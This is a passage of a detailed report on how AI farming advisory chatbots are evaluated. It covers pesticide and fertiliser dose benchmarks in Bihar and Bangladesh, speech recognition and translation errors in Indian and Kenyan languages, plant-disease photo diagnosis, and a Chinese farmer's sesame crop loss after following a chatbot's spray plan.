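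Digital Green also checked for contradictions in answers to 200 pesticide questions, using fine-tuned models together with a second model that rewrites the facts as a friendly reply. The contradiction rate was 1.4%, compared with 3.2% for the baseline models, or about three contradictions compared with six. If both systems were equally likely to produce contradictions, a split at least this uneven would still occur about half the time, so these counts do not establish that fine-tuning made the advice safer. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would require about 1,100 questions for each version. Doses more than twice the recommended amount occurred at most twice in any condition, too rarely for a comparison. Digital Green calls the result preliminary.

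The contradiction rate also misses some dangerous answers. If a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a product that the experts did not mention, the golden answer contains no dose for it to contradict. DG-Eval would count the recommendation only as an unmatched fact, like the harmless advice about weeding.

Two widely used fact-checking scores fell after fine-tuning, while F1 rose. FActScore, which checks each statement against Wikipedia, fell from 0.72 to 0.68. RAGAS, which checks whether the retrieved documents support an answer, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Wikipedia is unlikely to contain a urea schedule for rice in Bihar, so FActScore can mark a correct local recommendation as unsupported. RAGAS can do the same when the retrieved documents lack something that an expert knows.

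Another reason these scores missed the gain is that both mainly measure support for the statements in an answer, which makes them closer to precision than to recall. A model gets no credit for adding the second urea date that it used to leave out. DG-Eval's own precision also fell after fine-tuning, so the three methods agree more than the comparison with F1 suggests. Digital Green acknowledges that the fine-tuned model may simply have made more claims that general sources can't verify.

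### The Bengali chemical audit

*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) presents the Dhaka benchmark. The team collected 284 publications from 13 institutions, mostly Bangladeshi government bodies, and turned them into 85,979 questions and tasks. Many are variants of one another in six regional dialects. For example, the 11,224 treatment questions come from 1,440 underlying items. The reference answers on treatments are word-for-word extracts from the publications, and the team recorded the chemicals in each answer so that a grader can trace them to the source page.

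To audit a model's treatment advice, software first extracts the chemicals and doses from the reply. It then uses a dictionary of 210 names to convert each chemical's variant names, including Bengali spellings, to a standard name. It compares the result with the record for that question. A reply is correct if the chemical, dose and unit all match, and hallucinated if it recommends something that the record does not support. The remaining replies count as omissions.

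In one case, a farmer asks what to spray on rice with blast, a fungal disease. The government source recommends mancozeb at 2 grams per litre of water. The model recommends carbendazim at 5 grams, which the audit marks as a hallucination because neither the chemical nor the dose appears in the source. The advice is not necessarily wrong, since another official publication might recommend a different fungicide, but a farmer has no way of checking where the dose came from.

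Reza and colleagues tested five existing models and KrishokChat-4B, which they had fine-tuned themselves. Each model answered once with only the question and once with the correct source passage as well. The second condition imitates a RAG service that always retrieves the correct passage.

| Model | Correct, question only | Hallucinated, question only | Correct, with source text | Hallucinated, with source text |
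|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.64% | 15.90% | 51.73% | 4.91% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.73% | 9.83% | 54.05% | 4.05% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.92% | 9.47% | 49.79% | 7.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.29% | 2.02% | 41.33% | 4.62% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.43% | 1.73% | 30.64% | 5.49% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 35.55% | 8.96% | 34.97% | 6.07% |

The source text helped all five existing models, by 8 to 28 percentage points, but did not help KrishokChat-4B. Even with the right passage, no model answered much more than half the questions correctly, and between 4.05% and 7.00% of replies still contained a hallucinated treatment. Five of the models gave 14 to 21 such replies out of 346, so the differences between them are too small for a ranking. GPT-OSS-120B's percentages fit a total of 243 questions, which suggests that the team scored it on a smaller set.

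The models made these errors even when they had the right page, so better search would not remove them. A service built on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also fetches the wrong page some of the time, so the same models would probably make more errors there than in the benchmark.

The omissions are harder to interpret because some of them may still recommend a chemical. With the source text, at least 41% of each model's replies were neither correct nor hallucinated. After a second round of training, KrishokChat-4B was correct on 0% of questions without source text and hallucinated on 13%, which leaves 87% as omissions. Yet it named the right chemicals about as often as before. Reza and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy partly to doses written in a form that the exact-match rule rejects. The omissions therefore seem to include replies with the right chemical and an unmatched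 dose, and some of those doses may be wrong. If so, the 4.05% to 7.00% floor understates the problem.

A reply marked correct does not always contain a correct dose. When given the source text, GPT-OSS-120B answered 49.79% of questions correctly, but only 33.6% of its replies contained any number with a recognised farming unit. One likely reason for the low share of replies with units is that about a third of the treatment questions have answers that don't involve chemicals, such as planting clean seed.

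Much fertiliser advice comes in tables, so the team also gave models an official table and asked them to find or combine values in it. GPT-OSS-120B gave exactly the right answer to 44.78% of 335 questions, Gemini-2.5-FL to 34.63% and KrishokChat-4B to 2.09%. In one case, a model read the wrong row and gave a urea rate of 120 kg per hectare instead of 150. Formatting may partly explain some of the lowest scores, since Gemma-4-26B matched only 5.07% of answers exactly but scored 27.78% on a looser measure of word overlap.

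The general-knowledge test, which leaves out chemicals, shows that replies can earn high overall grades while containing unsupported numbers. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, scored the replies Gemini-2.5-FL gave when it had only the question. They averaged 4.96 out of 5 for helpfulness and almost 5 for safety, but an automatic check found unsupported numbers in 37% of them. When Gemini-2.5-FL also had the source text, that share fell to 32% and the average helpfulness score fell to 4.70, so the judge apparently rated the less accurate replies as more helpful.

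### Exact numbers and fertiliser

Exact matching suits pesticide advice better than fertiliser advice. A pesticide label sets a dose for a given crop and use, whereas the best amount of fertiliser depends on the soil and on fertiliser and crop prices. *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice* (2026) examined this for nitrogen on British wheat, using measured yields at different application rates. Price changes alone moved the most profitable rate from 219 to 174 kg of nitrogen per hectare.

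The measured best rates were also uncertain by about 23 kg of nitrogen per hectare, roughly the amount in a common 50 kg bag of urea. A chatbot's advice could therefore differ from the reference by a whole bag per hectare without being demonstrably worse. British wheat farmers use far more fertiliser than most smallholders can afford, so these figures will not apply in Bihar, but the same scoring problem will arise there. DG-Eval's written rules treat non-overlapping numeric ranges as a serious contradiction. Taken literally, they would flag 110 kg of urea against a reference of 120 kg, even though a farmer might do equally well with either.

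A fairer fertiliser test would estimate how much the farmer loses from an error. For example, applying 20 kg too little urea may slightly reduce the grain harvest, while applying 20 kg too much wastes cash that a family may have borrowed. DG-Eval and KrishokChat do not measure those losses.

### Real farmers' questions and evasive models

Reza and colleagues also collected 1,000 questions from outside their main dataset. For 300 of these, they asked farmers in Rajshahi and Natore districts what problem they would take to an extension officer that day. Another 483 came from public Facebook groups and 217 from a farming website. One of the researchers chose the official passage that best answered each question. An extension officer checked the passages chosen for 69 of the interview questions and agreed with all of them, but nobody independently checked those chosen for the Facebook and website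 questions.

The models answered 350 of these questions without source text. The team scored each reply from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the official answer and checked it for unsupported numbers.

| Model | Word overlap | Replies with unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 0.220 | 38.29% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.138 | 23.14% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 0.117 | 41.14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.084 | 14.29% |
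| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.008 | 1.71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0002 | 14.57% |

A correct reply may get a low overlap score because the official answers are raw extracts from manuals, and a short reply in everyday Bengali may share few words with them. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.113 on the general-knowledge questions, but its score here is so close to zero that a technical fault, such as replies in the wrong format, seems more likely than a lack of knowledge.

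LLaMA-3.1-8B's replies had almost nothing in common with the official answers, even though it looks safest in the last column, with unsupported numbers in only six replies. A chatbot that always told farmers to ask their extension officer would score a perfect 0% in that column, but it would be useless to a farmer whose officer serves 2,000 other people.

The treatment test shows that a model can look more reliable by evading questions. Without source text, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 43 correct recommendations and 6 hallucinated ones in 346 replies. Its hallucination rate was 1.73% of all replies, but 12% of the 49 that the audit marked as either correct or hallucinated. The equivalent figures for Gemini-2.5-FL were 15.90% and 27%. LLaMA-3.1-8B therefore had the lower rate on both measures, by a factor of about nine on the first and about two on the second. When it had the source text, it gave more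 correct recommendations and also more hallucinated ones.

An adviser should sometimes refuse to answer or ask for more information. Many real questions are short and leave out the crop or the symptoms, so a good adviser would ask about them, but doing so earns almost no credit when answers are scored by word overlap. Reza and colleagues therefore tested refusals and follow-up questions separately.

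### Omissions or wrong doses

Digital Green accepts the lower precision of its fine-tuned models because it considers leaving out a safety precaution or a detail of the dose riskier than including "a marginally imprecise recommendation". Reza and colleagues argue instead that "dosage errors, not omissions, are the failure mode most likely" to harm farmers. Neither team measured harm to crops or people, so both positions are judgements.

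They also weigh omissions against different errors, small inaccuracies for Digital Green and unsupported chemical doses for Reza and colleagues, so both could be right. Failing to mention that a farmer must wait 14 days before harvest is probably worse than getting the dose wrong by 5%, and recommending ten times the correct dose is probably worse than recommending nothing.

It also matters whether the farmer can notice the problem. If an answer names a pesticide without a dose, she knows that something is missing and can ask again, have someone read her the label, or ask the shopkeeper, though he may have an incentive to sell her more. If the answer leaves out gloves or the pre-harvest interval, she may never learn that they were needed. A wrong dose is just as hard to detect. Missing safety instructions should therefore be treated as seriously as wrong doses, while a missing dose is usually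 less dangerous than either.

Two of Digital Green's fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o Mini have almost the same F1, 51.8% and 52.7%, so the choice between them depends on which errors an operator fears more. An operator who fears omissions would choose the version with higher recall (50.3%), and one who fears wrong doses would choose the version with higher precision (66.2%), at least until someone checks how many of the unmatched facts are false.

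The dispute also affects what a service should do when its library has no relevant passage. Based on the Bengali results without source text, Gemini-2.5-FL would give about 312 more correct recommendations per 1,000 questions than LLaMA-3.1-8B, but also about 142 more hallucinated ones. LLaMA-3.1-8B, the more evasive model, is the better choice only if a hallucinated recommendation does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That seems unlikely for a mild fertiliser error but easy to believe for an error involving a highly toxic insecticide.

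When the right passage was available, Gemma-4-26B gave both the most correct recommendations and the fewest hallucinated ones, so the choice of model no longer depends on the dispute. Good source material is worth paying for whichever side is right.

Telephone answers are so short that a service may also have to choose between repeating the dose, so that the farmer has a second chance to hear it correctly, and giving the pre-harvest interval. The choice depends on whether wrong doses or omissions are the greater concern.

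A benchmark can make these choices visible by reporting separate scores instead of one. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts give separate marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, safety and three other qualities. Its rules tell a model to cite the label or another official source for pesticides and never to recommend a dose outside the label. Only the protocol has been published, so there are no results yet. DG-Eval and the KrishokChat audit also do not test whether a recommended product is currently registered for the farmer's crop. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes compliance with safety policy in its assessment of an advisory system for Ghana. Digital Green warns that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years, so even a golden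 answer can become unsafe.

### Tests of newer models

Neither benchmark shows how the leading models of December 2026 would perform. Digital Green's strongest unmodified model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times, and the Dhaka team tested mostly small or low-cost models. Digital Green also tested two larger and newer models, Qwen 3 235B and Kimi K2, and both scored below GPT-4o Mini. It concludes that fine-tuning on local facts matters more than size. But only about half of those two models' output was relevant to the question, and Digital Green acknowledges that its prompts may not have suited them.

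More recent models do well on general agronomy. AI AgriBench, the benchmarking service led by the Center for Digital Agriculture, tested models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on 416 questions drawn from American extension publications. Several scored above 95% for accuracy, and over half scored above 90%, according to the project's technical notes, *AI-AgriBench*. Chatbots had scored 19% to 43% in the weed scientists' test on American herbicide labels, so either the models had improved greatly or the questions were much easier.

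AI AgriBench's questions are probably easier because they leave out the choice of input products and any decision that depends on data from a particular farm, which account for most of the risk in pesticide advice. Experts reviewed 951 questions, and the final set contains only those that every reviewer rated as good. This makes the reference answers more reliable but removes questions on which experts disagree. Three LLM judges mark each answer as a whole, which can miss errors in individual facts, according to the project's notes. Fact-level checks and a safety score are still being planned.

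AI AgriBench also found that adding retrieval to a leading model did not significantly improve its accuracy, whereas the source text made a large difference in the Bengali treatment test. The two tests differed in both models and subject matter. Leading models were probably trained on a great deal of American extension advice and much less material from Bangladeshi government manuals. The American result is therefore not a good reason for an operator in Bihar or Malawi to do without a library of local documents.

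Two benchmarks from the last few months come closer to a real consultation but do not settle whether models recommend the right doses. *AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model examine photographs and search for similar cases before it gives advice on plant health. It scores the advice separately from the evidence behind it, which can show when good advice was a lucky guess. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored highest for advice, with 2.63 out of 4, followed by Qwen3-VL-8B with 1.72 and GPT-4o with 1.70. None of these is a leading model of late 2026. *AgroGround* (Alshehhi, Han and Anwer, 2026) tests whether a model can find and name a disease in a picture, but does not cover what to spray or how much.

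No one has yet published a test of late-2026 models on pesticide and fertiliser doses for smallholders. Newer models may well make fewer errors than those in the Bihar and Bengali tests, particularly when they have the right source text. Rerunning the old tests would be weak evidence of this, because both teams have put question-and-answer sets online and a new model may have seen them in training. A convincing test would need new questions, with answers from current labels and local recommendations.

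## Errors in speech recognition, translation and photo diagnosis

The Bihar and Bengali benchmarks used typed questions, so any mistake came from the model or its sources. Many farmers speak their question or send a photograph instead, and other software has to interpret it before a language model can answer. If that software makes a mistake, the model can correctly answer a different question from the one the farmer asked.

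### Mushrooms, mosquitoes and money

Collis and colleagues describe a speech recognition error in Hindi. Hindi speakers use the English word "mushroom" but may pronounce it *mushraum*. The software transcribed this as *machchharon*, a similar-sounding Hindi word for mosquitoes. The next step correctly translated that word as "mosquitoes", and the search step looked for matching material. The answer was no use to a mushroom grower, although only one step had gone wrong. A stronger language model could have worked out the intended question only if other words pointed to the crop, as in "how do I grow mosquitoes?"

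Translation can introduce errors even when the transcript is accurate. The Hindi word for paddy is *dhaan*, also spelled *dhan*. Translation systems from Google and Bhashini, among the best available, translate some spellings as "money". If a farmer asks when to sell her paddy, the model may receive a question about money and reply with advice on savings.

Both errors occurred in Hindi, which language software generally handles well. They involve words that are common on farms but rare in training data.

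### Speech recognition on farmers' recordings

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested up to ten systems on 10,934 recordings from FarmerChat. Farmers and extension workers made the recordings between June 2024 and February 2025. The table shows the system with the lowest word error rate in each language.

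| Language | System | Word error rate | Error rate weighted for farming words | Transcripts rated poor or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Google Speech-to-Text | 16.2% | 24.5% | 36.6% |
| Telugu | Google Speech-to-Text | 33.2% | 28.7% | 27.0% |
| Odia | Azure, main speaker only | 35.1% | 29.8% | 50.2% |

The weighted error rate counts a mistake in the name of a crop or pest four times as much as a mistake in an ordinary word. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Pro got slightly more words wrong than Google Speech-to-Text (18.5%), but its weighted rate was only 13.3%. An operator who looked only at the ordinary rate would pick Google Speech-to-Text, which does much worse on farming words.

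GPT-4o assigned the ratings in the last column. "Poor" means that errors in key terms would call for different advice, and "unusable" means that the transcript has a completely different meaning. Nobody checked these ratings against human judgement, and they may be unreliable, because Telugu was rated better than Hindi despite having twice the word error rate.

A later Digital Green paper lists the mistakes that matter most. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, counted the commonest confusions in the service's own Hindi recordings, including these:

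| What the farmer said | What the software wrote | Count |
|---|---|---|
| *davā* (medicine or pesticide) | *dāvā* (claim) | 335 |
| *khād* (fertiliser) | *khādya* (food) | 194 |
| *bīj* (seed) | *bīch* (in between) | 153 |
| *pattā* (leaf) | *patā* (address) | 144 |
| *ropne* (to transplant) | *rokne* (to stop) | 88 |
| *mūng* (green gram) | *munh* (mouth) | 74 |

A spelling checker would accept every word in the middle column. Digital Green built a list of 13,904 pairs of similar-sounding words and found that 74% of the pairs differ in meaning. Its automatic repair step does not swap words in those pairs, because choosing between them requires reading the whole sentence and a wrong guess would add an error to a correct transcript. The step therefore changed only 194 of more than 10,000 transcripts, lowering the word error rate in 37 and raising it in 17.

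Singh and colleagues also ran four current systems on 2,673 recordings in the same three languages. Without extra processing, word error rates ranged from 36.5% for IndicConformer, a small model that can run on a phone, to 43.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Azure. These rates are higher than the earlier ones partly because the scoring was stricter. Only the farmer's words counted as correct, so any bystander's speech that the software transcribed was an error.

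About one recording in five has more than one speaker, often because a relative or extension worker is helping the farmer with the app. On those recordings, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a word error rate of 82.5%, which fell to 48.0% after other software isolated the farmer's voice. That software keeps the loudest person who speaks for long enough, on the assumption that the farmer is holding the phone, but in the paper's own worked example the helper is holding it. Even on recordings with a single speaker, the four systems had error rates of 32% to 37%.

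Many of these errors do no harm, since a question can often be understood with a few words missing. A language model compared automatic Hindi transcripts with human ones and rated the farmer's point as lost in 6% of quiet recordings and 10% of noisy ones, and as only partly preserved in another 11% to 12%. The earlier ratings put more than a third of Hindi transcripts in the two worst categories. The tests used different recordings and rating scales, and both relied on AI ratings, so it remains uncertain what share of questions are seriously altered before they reach the model. In a small pilot, cleaning up noisy audio improved the transcripts but not the advice, because the hardest recordings were still transcribed wrongly, with different errors.

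Local vocabulary adds to the problem. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) describes a telephone agent that the Indian company Farm Vaidya built for Telugu speakers, with IFPRI as technical adviser. The open-source speech models the company tried had error rates of 50% or more, which it blames on dialect, slang and farm noise. Its staff went from village to village and collected more than 5,000 local terms that no existing dataset contained. KrishokChat's dialect questions are written, so they don't test how well software understands spoken dialect.

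Farm Vaidya aims for a word error rate below 3%, less than a tenth of the best Telugu result in Digital Green's test. Babu and Ramadugo give no measured rate for the finished agent. Ramadugo runs the company, so the article is better evidence of the failures during development than of their claim that the agent can now resolve farmers' questions.

### Gikuyu and the arithmetic of a chain

Good speech recognition is possible in a language with very little digital text, as the AIEP team behind FarmerChat showed for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. The team collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers. Reviewers validated 76 hours, with a pass rate of 81%, and the team used this material to fine-tune an existing speech model. According to Collis and colleagues, the fine-tuned model was the best Gikuyu speech recogniser then available and produced very good transcripts.

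The results were much worse once the team added translation. A language model scored how much of each question's meaning had survived, from 0 for nonsense, through 0.4 for "some meaning preserved", to 1 for perfect meaning and grammar. Because the scale combines meaning with grammar, which matters much less to a farmer, a clumsy translation with the right crop and dose may score lower than a fluent one with the wrong crop. An average also doesn't show how many questions were usable, since ten half-understood questions score the same as five perfect ones and five nonsensical ones.

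Collis and colleagues suspect that inconsistent accent marks cause the Gikuyu translation errors. Gikuyu writers put a tilde over some *i*'s and *u*'s to show a different pronunciation. But the language has no standard spelling, and different speech models and test sets used different marks. A native speaker can tell what is meant, but the translation models produced substantially different English depending on the mark. Converting all the marks to one form before translation would be a simple way to test this explanation, but they report no such test.

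Even the shortest chain for a spoken exchange needs four models. If each model is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, as in the eight-step example, all four are right in about 81% of exchanges (0.95⁴).

The errors are probably not independent. A noisy recording in a strong dialect is hard to transcribe, and the resulting text is hard to translate, so errors tend to occur in the same calls. If they always coincided, 95% of exchanges would be free of errors, and if they never did, 80% would be. The 81% figure is close to the worst case, if each model is right 95% of the time. But clustering means that the same people, such as speakers of a minority dialect, get most of the bad answers.

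A more serious problem is that a model may be right 95% of the time on clean text but much less often on real transcripts. Something like this seems to have happened with Gikuyu, where very good transcripts still led to poor translations. Testing each model separately and multiplying their accuracy rates would not have predicted the poor translations.

A better language model may not make up for speech recognition errors. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) passed imperfect transcripts to several language models. The stronger models gave better answers overall, but transcription errors reduced every model's performance by a similar proportion. In Korean, one wrong character can change the meaning of a question.

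Models that take speech directly don't need a transcript. In Jung and Choi's test, one such model did better on noisy recordings than a chain built around a similar language model. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation for Nigerian languages including Hausa and Yoruba, also found that the best direct systems, among them Gemini 3.1, outperformed a chain of separate models. Neither test used farmers' questions. Collis and colleagues cite evidence that models still reason better from text than from speech on many complex tasks, so a direct model might recognize the crop's name correctly but give worse advice about it. An operator that wants a transcript for checking errors, as Digital Green does, could make one separately at extra cost.

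### From laboratory pictures to field photographs

Photographs avoid the problem of language, but diagnosis software is sensitive to how people take them. *PlantVLM-Edge* (2026) describes the classic example, a 2016 study in which Mohanty and colleagues trained neural networks on 54,306 pictures from PlantVillage, a public collection covering 14 crops and 26 diseases. The networks' accuracy reached 99.35% on pictures from the collection but fell to about 31% on pictures from other sources.

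*A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) explains that laboratory photographs have plain backgrounds, steady light and a mostly unobstructed view of the leaf. A neural network trained on them can learn patterns that hold only in such pictures. *TinyCNN* (2026) measured which parts of an image influenced its network's answers. On field photographs, accuracy collapsed and the influence shifted from the leaf to the background.

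Models can diagnose plant disease accurately from photographs taken in fields. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 96.8% to 99.8% on images that a robot took in fields for Cornell University. The scores are probably high largely because the test images came from the same field campaigns as the training images. A smallholder's phone, field and crop variety may all differ from those used for the training images, so a developer's accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well a tool will diagnose her photographs unless the test used pictures from farmers like her.

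### An app against extension officers and farmers

The best comparison with human diagnosis tested PlantVillage Nuru, an app that identifies cassava problems offline. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) showed the app and 60 people in Tanzania, in six groups of ten, 170 photographs of leaves, mainly with cassava mosaic disease, cassava brown streak disease or green mite damage. Ten cassava experts had agreed on the correct answers.

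| Who made the diagnosis | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Researchers with cassava training | 86% |
| Nuru, June 2020 version | 65% |
| Extension officers with cassava training | 49% |
| Nuru, March 2018 version | 40% |
| Extension officers without it | 32% |
| Farmers with cassava training | 23% |
| Untrained researchers | 21% |
| Farmers without training | 12% |

The 2020 version clearly beat the officers and farmers, but the test was harder for people than real work because they had 15 seconds per picture and couldn't inspect the rest of the plant. The 2018 version scored from 30% to 54% depending on the phone, while the 2020 version stayed between 62% and 68%.

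In the field, the app recognised mosaic disease from a single leaf 59% of the time, mite damage 56% and brown streak only 21%. It recognised mild symptoms least often, 13% to 37% of the time, although a farmer gains most from catching a disease early. Growers control brown streak partly by choosing healthy stems for planting, so a farmer who relies on the app when it misses the disease may carry the virus into next year's crop.

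Checking six leaves per plant raised the scores to 93% for mosaic disease, 73% for brown streak and 93% for mites, and the developers built this into the app. It may also produce more false alarms. The brown streak score is close to what one would expect if a single correct leaf counted as a correct diagnosis for the plant, since a 21% chance per leaf gives a 76% chance over six leaves. If the app works that way, its 10% error rate on healthy leaves would produce at least one false alarm on 47% of healthy plants, assuming the errors were independent. Mrisho and colleagues tested only five healthy plants and don't give a six-leaf result for them.

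A later project gave phones with the app to 30 extension officers in Tanzania and Zambia. Its undated summary, *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)*, reports that both the app and the officers misdiagnosed green mites at high rates, although the six-leaf method had scored 93% on this problem.

### Multimodal models in 2026

General multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text, can attempt diagnoses for many more crops than Nuru, but they still have difficulty telling similar diseases apart. *MACE* (Roy, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 1,600 pictures of ten crops. The models received a list of possible diseases and written descriptions of their symptoms from an earlier project, *SAGE* (2026). *SAGE* had found that such descriptions, together with reference images, raised accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage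 points.

Roy and colleagues then added four written descriptions of similar pictures, each with the correct diagnosis. They tested the models on pictures from the same collections as these examples and from a collection the examples did not cover.

| Model and material | Same collections | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, symptom descriptions only | 42.8% | 50.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with four labelled examples | 62.2% | 57.0% |
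| Haiku 5.5, symptom descriptions only | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Haiku 5.5, with four labelled examples | 55.5% | 53.5% |

Accuracy varied widely by crop. With examples, Sonnet 5.5 correctly diagnosed 78% of mango pictures and 67% of rice pictures from the new collections, but only 20% of maize pictures. When none of the four examples showed the right disease, the model was generally less accurate than with no examples at all. An operator that collects its examples in one district could therefore make diagnosis worse in another. The test did not include Anthropic's most capable models, which might do better.

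Farmers' own photographs are often less clear than research images. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.16 million photographs sent to Digital Green's FarmerChat service by August 2026. An automatic quality check rejected 46.8% of those it judged, but Digital Green has not measured how many of the rejected photographs were usable. FarmerChat sent the others, along with some of the rejected ones, to Plantix, a commercial diagnosis tool, which failed to name a crop in 27% of cases. Plantix covers 81 crops, so a farmer growing anything else gets no diagnosis.

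The service also classified every named problem as a "disease", although 35.8% were insect pests and 10.3% were nutrient deficiencies. In India and Nigeria, nitrogen deficiency was the most commonly named problem. A farmer who hears only that her crop has a disease could buy a fungicide for a field that needs fertiliser.

Ganesh and colleagues compared seven systems on 10,335 of the photographs. DaViT-Base, a specialised image model trained by Digital Green, identified the crop correctly in 95.4% of them, compared with 91.5% for Plantix. Its exact diagnoses were correct about 31 percentage points more often than Plantix's. But "correct" mostly meant matching the verdict of a panel of five AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and DaViT-Base was trained on the same panel's labels. The panel is also an unreliable standard for diseases, because when its members identified one, their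 answers matched the panel's verdict only 66% to 78% of the time.

In photo diagnosis, one error can also cause another. DaViT-Base identifies the crop first and then selects only from diseases known to affect that crop, so if it misidentifies sorghum as maize, it may exclude the correct disease before analyzing the symptoms. For this reason, its designers did not limit the list of pests by crop, since a caterpillar looks the same on any plant.

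### What reading the question back would catch

Errors are more dangerous when the answer still seems sensible. A farmer would probably notice if a question about mushrooms produced an answer about mosquitoes. But if the software mistakes green gram for another bean, she may hear fluent advice on the right kind of pest with a dose meant for a different crop. Singh and colleagues report that FarmerChat's production system passes a garbled transcript to the model as if the farmer had typed it.

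The service can give the farmer a chance to correct her question by reading it back before answering, for example, "You are asking what to spray on green gram against caterpillars. Is that right?" She knows what she asked, even if she cannot judge the advice, so this should catch many mistakes in the crop, pest or quantity.

The service should read back the question that the language model received, translated into the farmer's language. Repeating the Hindi transcript would miss the paddy error, because the Hindi is still *dhan* and the mistake appears only in the English. The service should also rephrase key words, since *davā* and *dāvā* sound so alike that a farmer on a bad line may say yes to either. "A chemical to spray" would be much harder to confuse with "a claim".

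Each confirmation adds several seconds to a call. Singh and colleagues propose confirming only when the software has low confidence in an important word, such as a crop, a chemical or a dose. They have designed this step but not tested it. It would miss errors made with high confidence, and confirming the question cannot catch later mistakes, such as a unit changed when the answer is translated back.

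With a photograph, the service can ask the farmer to confirm the crop, which she can identify more reliably than any model, but she usually can't confirm the disease. In the Tanzanian test, even farmers with cassava training identified only 23% of the pictures correctly. A second photograph may help more. One of Digital Green's models generates requests for specific close-ups, such as the inside of a maize plant's funnel of young leaves, where caterpillars hide. It did so for 57.5% of the test photographs, including more than half of those where it had already named both the crop and the problem correctly. Many farmers would therefore have to go back to the field for a picture that did not change the diagnosis.

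## Reported crop losses and the records of deployed services

The best-documented case of a farmer losing a crop after following a chatbot's advice happened in eastern China in July 2026. The farmer used a general chatbot and farmed far more land than most smallholders. There is no known public report of a similar loss caused by FarmerChat, Ulangizi, Kisan e-Mitra or Bharat-VISTAAR. The lack of reports is weak evidence that their advice is safe, because such losses can easily go unreported and operators publish little about their mistakes.

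### The sesame field in Chuzhou

The farmer is a 67-year-old man named Wu from Chuzhou, Anhui province. The fullest account is *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), which the Guangdong newspaper New Express (新快报) ran on 1 August from reporting by Litchi News. Wu had started using an AI app more than a year earlier. He asked it when to spray and fertilise, found the answers fairly complete, and gradually stopped doubting them.

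On 10 July Wu asked the chatbot how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. When he added that he wanted to spray by drone, it wrote him a full plan that recommended two herbicides and two insecticides, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*. Wu mixed all four and sprayed his whole field of 150 mu (10 hectares).

The plants were dying by the next day. "The weeds and the seedlings died together, and the seedlings died faster," Wu said. *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), from the technology site ITHome, puts the expected loss at about 150,000 yuan, a little over $20,000.

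Wu asked the chatbot what had happened, and it replied that fomesafen, one of the herbicides in its own plan, had killed the sesame. The model could evidently produce the right information once the question mentioned dead seedlings, which is a strong hint. Automatically asking the model whether each product in the plan was safe on sesame might have caught the mistake before he sprayed, but nobody has reported trying this.

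The conversation had a small-print warning at the top that AI output could be wrong and needed checking, but Wu had never noticed it. He told the reporter that one reminder to be careful, given with the plan, would have prevented the loss. He may be right, but he could not have learned from a general reminder which of the four products to worry about.

The app's customer service said the app had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet. Staff promised to look for the source of the error and recorded Wu's loss, but the reporter had heard nothing more by the time of publication.

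Most of the coverage does not name the app. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), a post from a Guizhou television channel, identifies it as Doubao, a general chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, according to 财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026), and its terms of service make users responsible for the results of acting on its answers.

### What Wu sprayed and why it kills sesame

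Some reports garbled the names of the chemicals, so English-language readers could easily have missed the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine translation of a Taiwanese article and printed names that no pesticide label uses. The Chinese names in the chat record are unambiguous.

| Name in the chat record | English name | Name in Tom's Hardware | What it is for |
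|---|---|---|---|
| 高效氟吡甲禾灵 | Haloxyfop-P-methyl | "high-efficiency flupyrimethalin" | Killing grasses |
| 氟磺胺草醚 | Fomesafen | "flusulfasulfaether" | Killing broadleaf weeds |
| 噻虫嗪 | Thiamethoxam | "thiamethoxazine" | Killing sap-sucking insects |
| 甲维盐 | Emamectin benzoate | "methyl salt" | Killing caterpillars |

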